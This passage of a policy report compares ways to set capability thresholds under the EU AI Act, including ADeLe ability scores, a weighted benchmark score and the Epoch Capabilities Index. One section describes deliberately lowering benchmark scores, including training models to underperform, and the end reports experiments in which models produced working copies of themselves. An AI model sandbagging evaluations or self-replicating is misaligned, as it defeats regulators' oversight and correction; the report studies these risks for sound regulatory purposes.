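The choice of domains probably explains much of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step raised their scores for reasoning and abstraction, even in small models, while knowledge scores depended mostly on size. The four domains include no knowledge scale, which favours small reasoning models. Across all 16,108 questions, GPT-4o answered 71.3% correctly and the 14-billion-parameter model 69.8%, the reverse of their order in the ranking. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, which developed the method, played down the initial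 choice of abilities because a predictor can learn which of them matter for a given model. That holds for prediction, but an average with fixed weights cannot adjust in this way, so the choice of domains determines which models pass.

A cutoff of 4.0 also conflicts with the rest of the Act. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the Act's systemic-risk tier includes only general-purpose models, and Llama's score of 3.73 is below the cutoff, so the model would be in neither tier.

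The margins are also small. If a model's odds of success fall by a factor of three with each extra level, a score of 3.90 in a single domain means getting about 47% of level-4 questions right, and a score of 4.13 means about 54%. A few disputed labels or a different test setting could close much of that gap. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at its low reasoning setting, so the top score in the table depends partly on how they configured the model. A developer trying to avoid the duties could bring the 14-billion-parameter model below 4.0 by lowering its score in one of the four domains by a little over half a level. Burden and colleagues recognise that developers could game scores near a threshold, and they recommend controlled test sites, checks for leaked questions and reworded versions of the tests.

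In this sample, a cutoff of about 3.25 would be easier to defend. No model averages between 2.85 and 3.58, so the same eight models qualify under any of the three means, and a modest measurement error wouldn't change which ones do. GPT-4o and the large Llama model both qualify. Burden and colleagues worry that cutoffs this low include too many models, but that mistake does fairly little harm when the result is a duty to write documentation. The gap may not last, since it depends on which 15 models they tested.

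### Why the report sets no number

Burden and colleagues don't recommend a cutoff. They leave the choice to the competent authority, which would have to interpret the Act, and they want it to publish its reasons and review the number as models improve. This is sensible as far as it goes, because how many companies should have to write documentation is a policy question that can't be answered with psychology. But their own trial already included a policy judgement, since they focused on cutoffs between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would count.

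The report also leaves open whether "competently" means as well as most people or as well as a rare expert. Elsewhere, it gives a human-normed score of 50% as an example of a passing mark. If that means doing about as well as a typical person, it is a far lower bar than level 4, where one person in 1,000 or fewer is supposed to succeed. The authority would have to choose between the two meanings, and the four-domain method works with either.

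Regular reviews could also cause a model that had not changed to lose its general-purpose status, if the authority raised the cutoff every time the best models improved. That would conflict with the definition of a general-purpose model, which, unlike the systemic-risk standard, does not depend on how good other models are. ADeLe's fixed levels allow the authority to avoid this by leaving the cutoff where it is.

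The Commission has not adopted the method, but the researchers have continued to pursue the idea. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) quote the Act's definition in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, published in April 2026, and suggest that ability profiles could yield a measure of generality. Hernández-Orallo, one of the report's four authors, now sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

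### Whether newer models would be as balanced

The finding that the type of mean hardly matters depends on models having balanced scores, and there is reason to doubt that this will continue. The most capable model in the sample, o1, was also the least balanced. Its scores typically differed from their average by almost 0.9 of a level, by the same calculation as for GPT-4o. A model that scored 5.5 in three domains and 1.5 in the fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 4.5, a geometric mean of 3.97 and a harmonic mean of 3.3. At a cutoff of 4.0, it would pass on the arithmetic mean and under a three-of-four rule, but fail on the geometric and harmonic means and under an all-must-pass rule.

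ADeLe may also make models look more balanced than they are, because a weakness in one domain lowers their scores in others. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a 2026 post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model that is excellent at formal sciences, with a score of 6, and very poor at natural sciences, with a score of 1. The model will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because it lacks the natural science. But ADeLe counts the failure against its formal sciences score and leaves the question out of its natural sciences score.

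The kind of mean may not matter for the strongest models at a cutoff of 4.0. The Policy Lab found that, among 21 models, the best score on each of the 18 scales had passed level 5. If a single model is above 4.0 in all four domains, every mean and every counting rule gives the same answer, however uneven its scores are. The kind of mean will matter for models that are excellent in some domains and weak in others, such as small models built mainly for coding or mathematics.

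Scores above 5 are much less reliable because no question in the current set has a label above 5 and few reach it. The ADeLe Team counts 19 questions that measure attention at level 5 and one that measures verbal expression at that level. A score such as o1's 5.33 comes largely from extending the fitted curve past the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the top of the first one, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions. A threshold meant to pick out the most capable models needs these harder questions, though a general-purpose cutoff of 4.0 or lower does not.

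## A European proposal for a weighted benchmark score with a reference model

The four-domain test decides whether a model is general-purpose. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), also in the Joint Research Centre's collection, concerns the AI Act's upper tier, where a model's abilities must match those of the most advanced models. It suggests combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a known reference model. Under this proposal, a model that scores at least as high as the reference model has high-impact capabilities.

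The proposal is a composite threshold with an averaging rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues try it on 33 real models and publish every score, so readers can check how small changes would affect the result. They call the trial a proof of concept with known failures and leave open whether the method is legally suitable for classifying models.

### The basket of benchmarks

A benchmark belongs in the basket if researchers widely accept it, if it measures general ability or adds a skill the others miss, and if leading models have not yet reached its ceiling. It should also be public and cheap to run. As rough limits, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest $1,000 for running a benchmark and three days of one skilled person's time. They propose six:

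- MMLU-Pro, exam-style questions on many subjects, with ten answer options each
- GPQA-diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software, cut to a sample of 50
- MLE-bench, machine-learning engineering tasks, in its shorter "lite" version

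The trial uses only the first four. The other two test whether a model can work as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the ability that matters most for replication. The trial score therefore measures how well a model answers questions and writes short programs.

### How principal component analysis produces one score

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many measurements with a few numbers. If we plot models' mathematics scores against their science scores, the points form a long, slanted cloud, because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud. A model's position on that line is a single number that keeps as much as possible of the difference between models. The same procedure works with four benchmarks.

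The method has three steps:

1. Standardise each benchmark. Subtract the average score m of all the models and divide by the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the scores spread. A score x becomes z = (x − m) / s.
2. Find the direction along which the models differ most. This is a set of weights v₁ to v₄, whose squares add up to 1, chosen to make the variance of v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + v₄z₄ as large as possible.
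3. Project each model onto that direction by working out this sum for its own scores. The result is its score on the first principal component.

A score of zero means that a model is average for the group. Hobbhahn and colleagues take the method from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied it to 77 open models and interpreted the first component as general capability. Researchers dispute whether a single general ability lies behind such scores, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds that the component is largely a proxy for model size.

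### The formula and the 0.99 line

Once the averages and standard deviations are fixed, the three steps reduce to one line of arithmetic:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P, G, M and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Its weighted scores are 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 gives 0.98. With unrounded weights the result is 0.993. Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 only because that is roughly GPT-4o's score.

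After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. Each point on GPQA-diamond counts for much more than a point on HumanEval, mostly because GPQA-diamond scores varied less between models, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with 20 or more on the other benchmarks.

Because the weights are so even, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that takes a plain average of the four scores, or lets the regulator choose the weights. GPT-4o's plain average is 63.8%. The same nine models reach or pass GPT-4o under both versions, so on this evidence the plain average, which anyone can check, is better for a rule that companies have to follow.

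### Screening out weak models cheaply

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages so that not every developer has to run every benchmark. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the regulator assumes that it does not have high-impact capabilities, and it needs no further testing. The other models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where they need at least 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass both go on to the remaining tests and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

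The MMLU-Pro cutoff removes 19 of the 33 models, and the next step removes three more. The 11 that remain include all nine at or above the 0.99 threshold, so the screen would have avoided running the expensive tests on two-thirds of the models without missing any of those nine.

It does change the rule, however, because a model must pass each of three benchmarks before the averaging rule applies. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 75% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval would be exempt, even though it would score about 2.97, far above the threshold.

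The screen also makes the rule easier to game. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score in the trial, 3.11. To bring that score below 0.99 by lowering the result on a single benchmark, a company would have to cut GPQA-diamond from 66% to under 2%, which would not be credible. But it could make the model fail the screen just by cutting MMLU-Pro from 79% to under 65%. A regulator could reduce this weakness and keep most of the savings by exempting only models that fail at least two of the three early benchmarks.

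### Three questions on a science test

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scores 0.94 and falls 0.05 short of the threshold. Since a full mark on GPQA-diamond is worth 3.27, the gap equals about 1.6 percentage points on that benchmark, or three more correct answers out of 198. A score near 44% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, roughly twice the gap, so the trial cannot show whether Mistral Large is really less capable than GPT-4o.

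Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the method is by adding random noise to the scores and removing benchmarks or models. They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that switch, so 1 means an identical ranking. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points gave a tau of 0.97. Removing one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

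These figures describe the whole ranking, but the legal outcome depends on which side of the threshold each model falls. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.97 means that nine pairs switched order. That is a small number, but it could change which models cross the threshold if one of the nine pairs is GPT-4o and a model just below it.

The published scores allow a more direct test. If we drop one benchmark and keep the weights for the other three, at least one model changes sides every time:

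- Without MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini move above GPT-4o.
- Without GPQA-diamond, Mistral Large moves above it.
- Without HumanEval, Mistral Large again moves above it.
- Without MATH-level-5, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B falls below it.

Recalculating the weights would shift these results a little, and two of Mistral Large's leads are very small. But the choice of benchmarks still matters for models near the threshold, even though it barely affects the overall ranking.

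The first component explains 69% of the variance in the trial, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. Ruan and colleagues found nearly 80% for the first component and about 97% for the top three together. The score leaves out the other 31%, which consists of differences such as being better at mathematics than at coding. Two models with the same score can therefore have quite different strengths, so a regulator concerned about a particular danger also needs to look at the separate results.

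### When a test run fails

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored −2.66 and came 31st out of 33. It kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the older model it builds on, scored 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the failure and suspect there may be others.

There are probably other faulty results. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would earn 10%, yet solved 80% of the HumanEval tasks. A regulator could check for multiple-choice scores well below chance. Such a score almost always means that the test went wrong, and the test should be rerun before anyone classifies the model.

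Failed runs also distort other models' scores, because the formula's averages and standard deviations come from all 33 models. R1 and QwQ account for about a third of the variance in the GPQA-diamond scores. Without them, the standard deviation would fall from 15 points to about 13, and each point on the benchmark would count for more. Two older Llama models both have a GPQA-diamond score of 39.3%, exactly the benchmark's average, so their scores look like filled-in values. The trial did fill in a small number of missing entries. A regulator that published an official formula would have to clean the reference models' data as carefully as it tested new models.

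### Which models each line catches

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Comparing this list with the trial shows how differently the two thresholds work. The table covers the models that cross at least one of them.

| Model | Weighted score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over the 0.99 line? | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
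| o3-mini | 3.11 | Not published | Yes | Probably not |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Not published | Yes | Probably |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | Not published | Yes | Probably not |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | Not on the list | Yes | Unclear |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
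| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes (reference) | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.94 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

Four models exceed both thresholds. At least four exceed only the score threshold, all of them small or efficiently trained. The three that exceed only the compute threshold are large models that newer ones had overtaken. In the clearest contrast, Llama 3.1 405B used nearly five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B but scored well below it.

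The compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are weak evidence because Epoch AI estimated them from benchmark results, which makes the comparison partly circular. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tested the method on Qwen2.5-72B, whose compute it knew, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, on the wrong side of the threshold. The figures for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 are firmer because they are based on the size of the model and its training data.

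Under the Act, a company whose large model has fallen behind could use a low score to contest the presumption. The AI Office could also use the score to find capable models below 10^25 FLOP, whose providers do not have to notify anyone. A provider, or an outsider with access to the model, can calculate the score in a few days from public tests, without the company's training records.

### The reference model is a policy choice

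Hobbhahn and colleagues call their use of GPT-4o arbitrary. They took it as the reference model for February 2025 and write that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They think the regulator should choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

The choice of reference model matters more than how carefully the weights are set. With o1-preview as the reference, two of the 33 models qualify. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet six do, with GPT-4o nine, and with Llama 3.1 405B thirteen. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that an updated threshold should fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. The regulator must therefore decide which models are in the group before setting the threshold. The score then extends that judgement consistently to new models.

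A reference model has advantages over a bare number. Legislators and companies can interpret "at least as capable as GPT-4o" but not a score of 0.99. If the regulator changes the benchmarks, it can test the reference model again and keep the same standard. This works only while the same version of the model remains available. An open model would therefore be a safer reference than one that a company can alter or withdraw, because a regulator can store it and rerun it for years.

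The trial results also suggest a better place for the line than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.78, and the next model down, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 1.34. A line halfway between them would be about 0.22 from each, or nearly seven points on GPQA-diamond, so a few questions would no longer decide any model's status. This gap is a good reason to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level over a slightly different one, but it doesn't show whether models at that level are dangerous.

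### Saturated benchmarks and six-month updates

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues count one as saturated if the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, which is usually 100%. The regulator may lower the ceiling if the test's answer key contains errors.

Results since 2025 show that this definition is too narrow. According to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, the five leading models on GPQA-diamond in April 2026 scored between 90.1% and 91.9%. The rule would keep the benchmark because these scores are at least eight points below the ceiling. But the benchmark has 198 questions, so the 1.8-point gap between the first and fifth models could easily be due to chance.

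Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a definition that detects this. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance would produce, and turn the result into an index from 0 to 1:

Index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

By this formula, the April scores on GPQA-diamond give an index of about 0.97, which counts as very high saturation. The method treats a test as smaller than it is so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. If all 198 questions counted in full, the index would be about 0.68, in the upper moderate range. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

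Several benchmarks in the proposed basket soon became less useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought it plausible that HumanEval was saturated by May 2025. According to a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, about 18 months after publishing the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues explain that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly depend on whether a model's training data included the same software.

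Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden benchmarks as one remedy, because their questions would be less likely to leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated as much as public ones, but this is weak evidence because they had only four private benchmarks. Their finding that larger tests saturate less was more consistent. This is a reason not to cut SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 50, which would also raise the standard error of a 50% score from about 2 percentage points to 7.

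To keep up, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to revise the benchmarks, the line, the table of models and the testing instructions every six months. This would be difficult because Article 51(3) (in the text on ai-act-law.eu) requires a delegated act to supplement the benchmarks, the same slow procedure as changing the compute threshold. The Commission could instead put the method into guidelines, as it did with the 10^23 FLOP criterion, and revise them as often as it liked, but they would not be binding.

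Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that a group of experts from several disciplines choose the benchmarks. The nearest existing body is the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and in November they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations.

Saturation is mainly a problem for a threshold that moves with the frontier. HumanEval can't rank the best models of 2026, but it still separates models that write working programs from those that don't. The 2025 benchmarks would still work for a regulator that wanted to catch every model at least as capable as GPT-4o, for as long as that level remained a concern. Under the six-month updates, a model can drop off the list because newer ones are better, and Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this as a consequence of the Act's definition.

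### Underperforming on purpose

Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a legal duty that applies above a certain score gives some of them a reason to want lower ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to lower a score. A developer could train a model to do badly, either on everything or on the one benchmark that lowers the total most, or it could leave the model unchanged and run the tests badly.

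Their proposed countermeasures are:

- a ban on training with the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, enforced through statistical checks and whistleblowers
- exact instructions for each test, including how to prompt the model and how many runs to average
- hidden questions that can reveal a suspicious gap between public and private results
- a rule that the regulator's result replaces the provider's if the regulator gets a substantially better one with the same methods

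They also expect reputation to help, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model.

The Commission has had the power to run such tests itself since August 2026, so the last of these is now practical. The instructions still need work. They specify step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples, a fixed setting for randomness and, for most tests, an average of three runs, but they don't specify a token limit. A low limit accidentally ruined DeepSeek-R1's result, and a company could choose one deliberately. Providers have even more room to lower their scores on agent tests, because they build the software around the model and only have to include a few basic tools.

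The countermeasures are weakest for models just above the line, whose developers have the most to gain from lowering their scores. A model that scores 1.04 needs to get only three more questions wrong on GPQA-diamond to fall below the line. No statistical check could distinguish this from bad luck, and the regulator's own result would not be "substantially" better. The developer's reputation would not suffer either, since few customers care about 1.5 points. One solution is to set the line for testing a little below the line for duties. For example, a model within 0.2 of GPT-4o would have to go through the Commission's own tests, and a developer would have to give up about six points on GPQA-diamond, instead of one or two, to avoid them. In the trial, this would have added Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini to the models that need a closer look.

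### Adding safety benchmarks

Vanschoren (2025), one of the three researchers, also wrote *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study on tests that measure harmful behaviour directly. Vanschoren argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model somewhat behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon, and a general score would not reveal this.

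Vanschoren proposes two triggers, one for capability and one for safety, and two tiers of testing. In the first tier, every general-purpose model takes the basket of benchmarks and some cheap tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model goes on to the second tier if it reaches the capability threshold, shows warning signs in those tests, or is meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis. The second tier consists of more expensive tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vanschoren would review the tests every six months, as with the weighted score.

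The study isn't clear about how the two triggers combine. It recommends classifying models on "a combination" of high capabilities and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model needs both. Elsewhere it describes safety benchmarks as a way to find risky models whatever their general ability, which implies that either is enough. If a model needed both, a frontier model that behaved well in tests would escape the duties, although someone might later remove or bypass its safeguards. Requiring both also fits badly with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are enough on their own. If either were enough, the safety trigger would add weaker models with dangerous tendencies. That rule is more useful for public safety, though the Commission could apply it only to models whose capabilities or impact it considered equivalent to those at the frontier.

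Safety benchmarks are not ready to carry much legal weight. Vanschoren describes them as immature, with limited coverage and no common standards. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly advanced, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some results are already informative. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark that tries to get dangerous or illegal answers from models across 12 kinds of hazard. But such a failure rate shows that a model will answer harmful requests, and a weak model may do so without giving any useful information.

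*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in coverage by using a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six common benchmarks according to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for these models. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The study covered only question sets and left out specialised tests, so tests for these abilities may exist elsewhere. RepliBench, for example, measures several of the skills needed for self-copying. But a regulator who built the safety trigger from the benchmarks that companies already report would have almost no evidence about loss of control, and would have to commission or borrow tests that provide it.

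## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a trigger

The weighted score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed requires giving every model the same tests and replacing those tests when they become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires neither, because Epoch AI calculates it from whatever benchmark results exist for each model and updates it as new ones arrive. It already covers well over a hundred models, so a regulator could use it as a composite threshold without building anything. In November 2026, the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposed roughly this.

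### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. If some students sat both papers, their results show which was harder, and the examiners can then place everyone on one scale. Epoch AI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

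expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as ADeLe's, but difficulty in Epoch AI's index depends on how models perform, whereas ADeLe uses written rubrics to fix a question's difficulty before any model answers it.

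WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index score of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

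Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, starting with wide ranges of possible values and narrowing them to those that fit the results. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model's training compute, release date and developer do not affect its value. This makes the index a useful independent check on a compute threshold. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the original method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped to write it.

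The benchmark weights follow from the formula rather than from anyone's choice. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, the information each gives about a model near that benchmark's difficulty grows with the square of the benchmark's slope, so an ARC-AGI result counts about seven times as much as a WeirdML result. Benchmarks also lose influence as models master them. With a typical amount of noise, a score of 95% gives roughly a quarter as much information as a score of 50%. The index therefore gives less weight to saturated benchmarks without a six-monthly review, provided that someone keeps adding harder ones.

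The index is still an averaging rule. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 50% on each has an index value of 150, and so does a model that scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. If the second benchmark measured a skill needed to carry out a dangerous plan, the two models would pose very different risks despite having the same index value.

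### The scale and the latest scores

The index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and every other model placed relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, a single value means nothing by itself, but differences between models are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Each value comes with a 90% range. The table shows some models that led the index when they came out, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

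| Model | Released | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151–155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Epoch AI took this data and entered the index at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 19 November Astra's value was 169, according to ptd. By the end of that month two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index.

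The ranges are wide compared with the pace of progress. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so Fable 5's range of 6.4 points covers more than five months of progress. A threshold of 160 would have been awkward to enforce on 1 September. Four models had central values above 160, but none had its whole range above it, and three more had central values below 160 with ranges that extended above it. A rule requiring the bottom of the range to exceed 160 would have covered none of these seven models, while a rule requiring only the top to exceed it would have covered all of them. The second rule is the cautious choice for a duty to run more tests.

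A model's score can also change when the model itself has not. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, and warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data. Astra's rise from 166 to 169 may have come from refitting, new results or both, but in any case a threshold of 168 would have placed a new duty on its developer. Judging a model by the version of the index in force when its developer notifies the regulator would solve this.

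The index does better than the weighted score when a test run fails. A failed run left DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, but the index puts it at 140, above every other model in the index at the time except o1. The two methods also disagree about models near GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of GPT-4o on the weighted score, but the index places it between two versions of GPT-4o, with all three within 0.3 points of one another. A rule covering any model at least as capable as GPT-4o would therefore include or exclude Llama depending on which method and which version of GPT-4o it used.

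### An index with hand-picked parts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a simpler general-capability index. Its staff choose the tests and their weights. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests, including GPQA Diamond and tests of professional work, banking and command-line work.

The two indices ranked the leading models of September 2026 in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra at 61, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Lee's breakdown suggests that the rankings differ because an index with more mathematics favours Astra. Astra would score a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 would score 167.

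The hand-picked index is easier to understand, but its editors can change what it measures. Within a week of Astra's release, the French site Le Recul reported in *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) that the scores of 66 and 61 came from an outdated version and that both models scored 53 on the current one. A legal threshold of 60 would have covered both models under the old version and neither under the new one. Epoch AI's anchors protect against this kind of jump by keeping GPT-5 at 150 when the benchmarks change.

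### Whether one number can describe a model

A single index makes sense only if benchmark scores are mostly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this by applying principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A model that does better on one benchmark therefore tends to do better on the others.

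The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at running tasks in a simulated company, operating a computer's desktop and building factories in a video game, but badly at understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The analyst thought it looked like skill at agent tasks combined with weakness at vision and maths. A colleague who saw the same list said, "it's Claude". The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Lee's figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 fit the same pattern about a year later.

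The first component could be so large for two reasons. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark tables. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

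The usefulness of a composite threshold depends almost entirely on which explanation is right. If ability is deep, a high index value is a warning about skills nobody has tested, such as helping to run a ministry or evading a shutdown. If it is contingent, the index describes only the skills its benchmarks cover, and a model could reach any value without having a particular dangerous ability, or gain that ability without the value changing much. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what developers trained for, and benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

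Earlier factor studies found larger first components, explaining nearly 80% of the variance for Ruan and colleagues and 69% for Hobbhahn and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues object to such methods because the factors change with the sample of models and benchmarks, and the three results support this objection. Adding more agent tasks and more developers with different specialities will probably shrink the general component. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the results look more uniform than they are.

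Their second objection is that a single dimension represents uneven capability profiles poorly. Epoch AI accepts this for specialised models, which may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a rule based on the index would also need single-domain thresholds.

### Whether the index predicts dangerous abilities

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 of them. Some models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber value but no general one because they lack enough results on the other benchmarks. A trigger based on the general index could not have classified that model. The cyber value can show a one-off jump in hacking ability, or which models are unusually good at hacking for their general level, but not whether hacking is improving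 faster than everything else over the long run, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The replication experiments by Air and colleagues allow a rough check of the general index, because Epoch AI has values for seven of the models they tested.

| Model | Index, September 2026 | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143 | 6% |
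| Qwen3.6-35B | 145 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 150 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 33% |

The two models that scored above 152 succeeded in at least a third of their runs, while the five below it succeeded in at most a sixth. This suggests that a threshold near 152 would have some connection to a real danger. No other composite cutoff considered so far has this support, although seven models are a very small sample.

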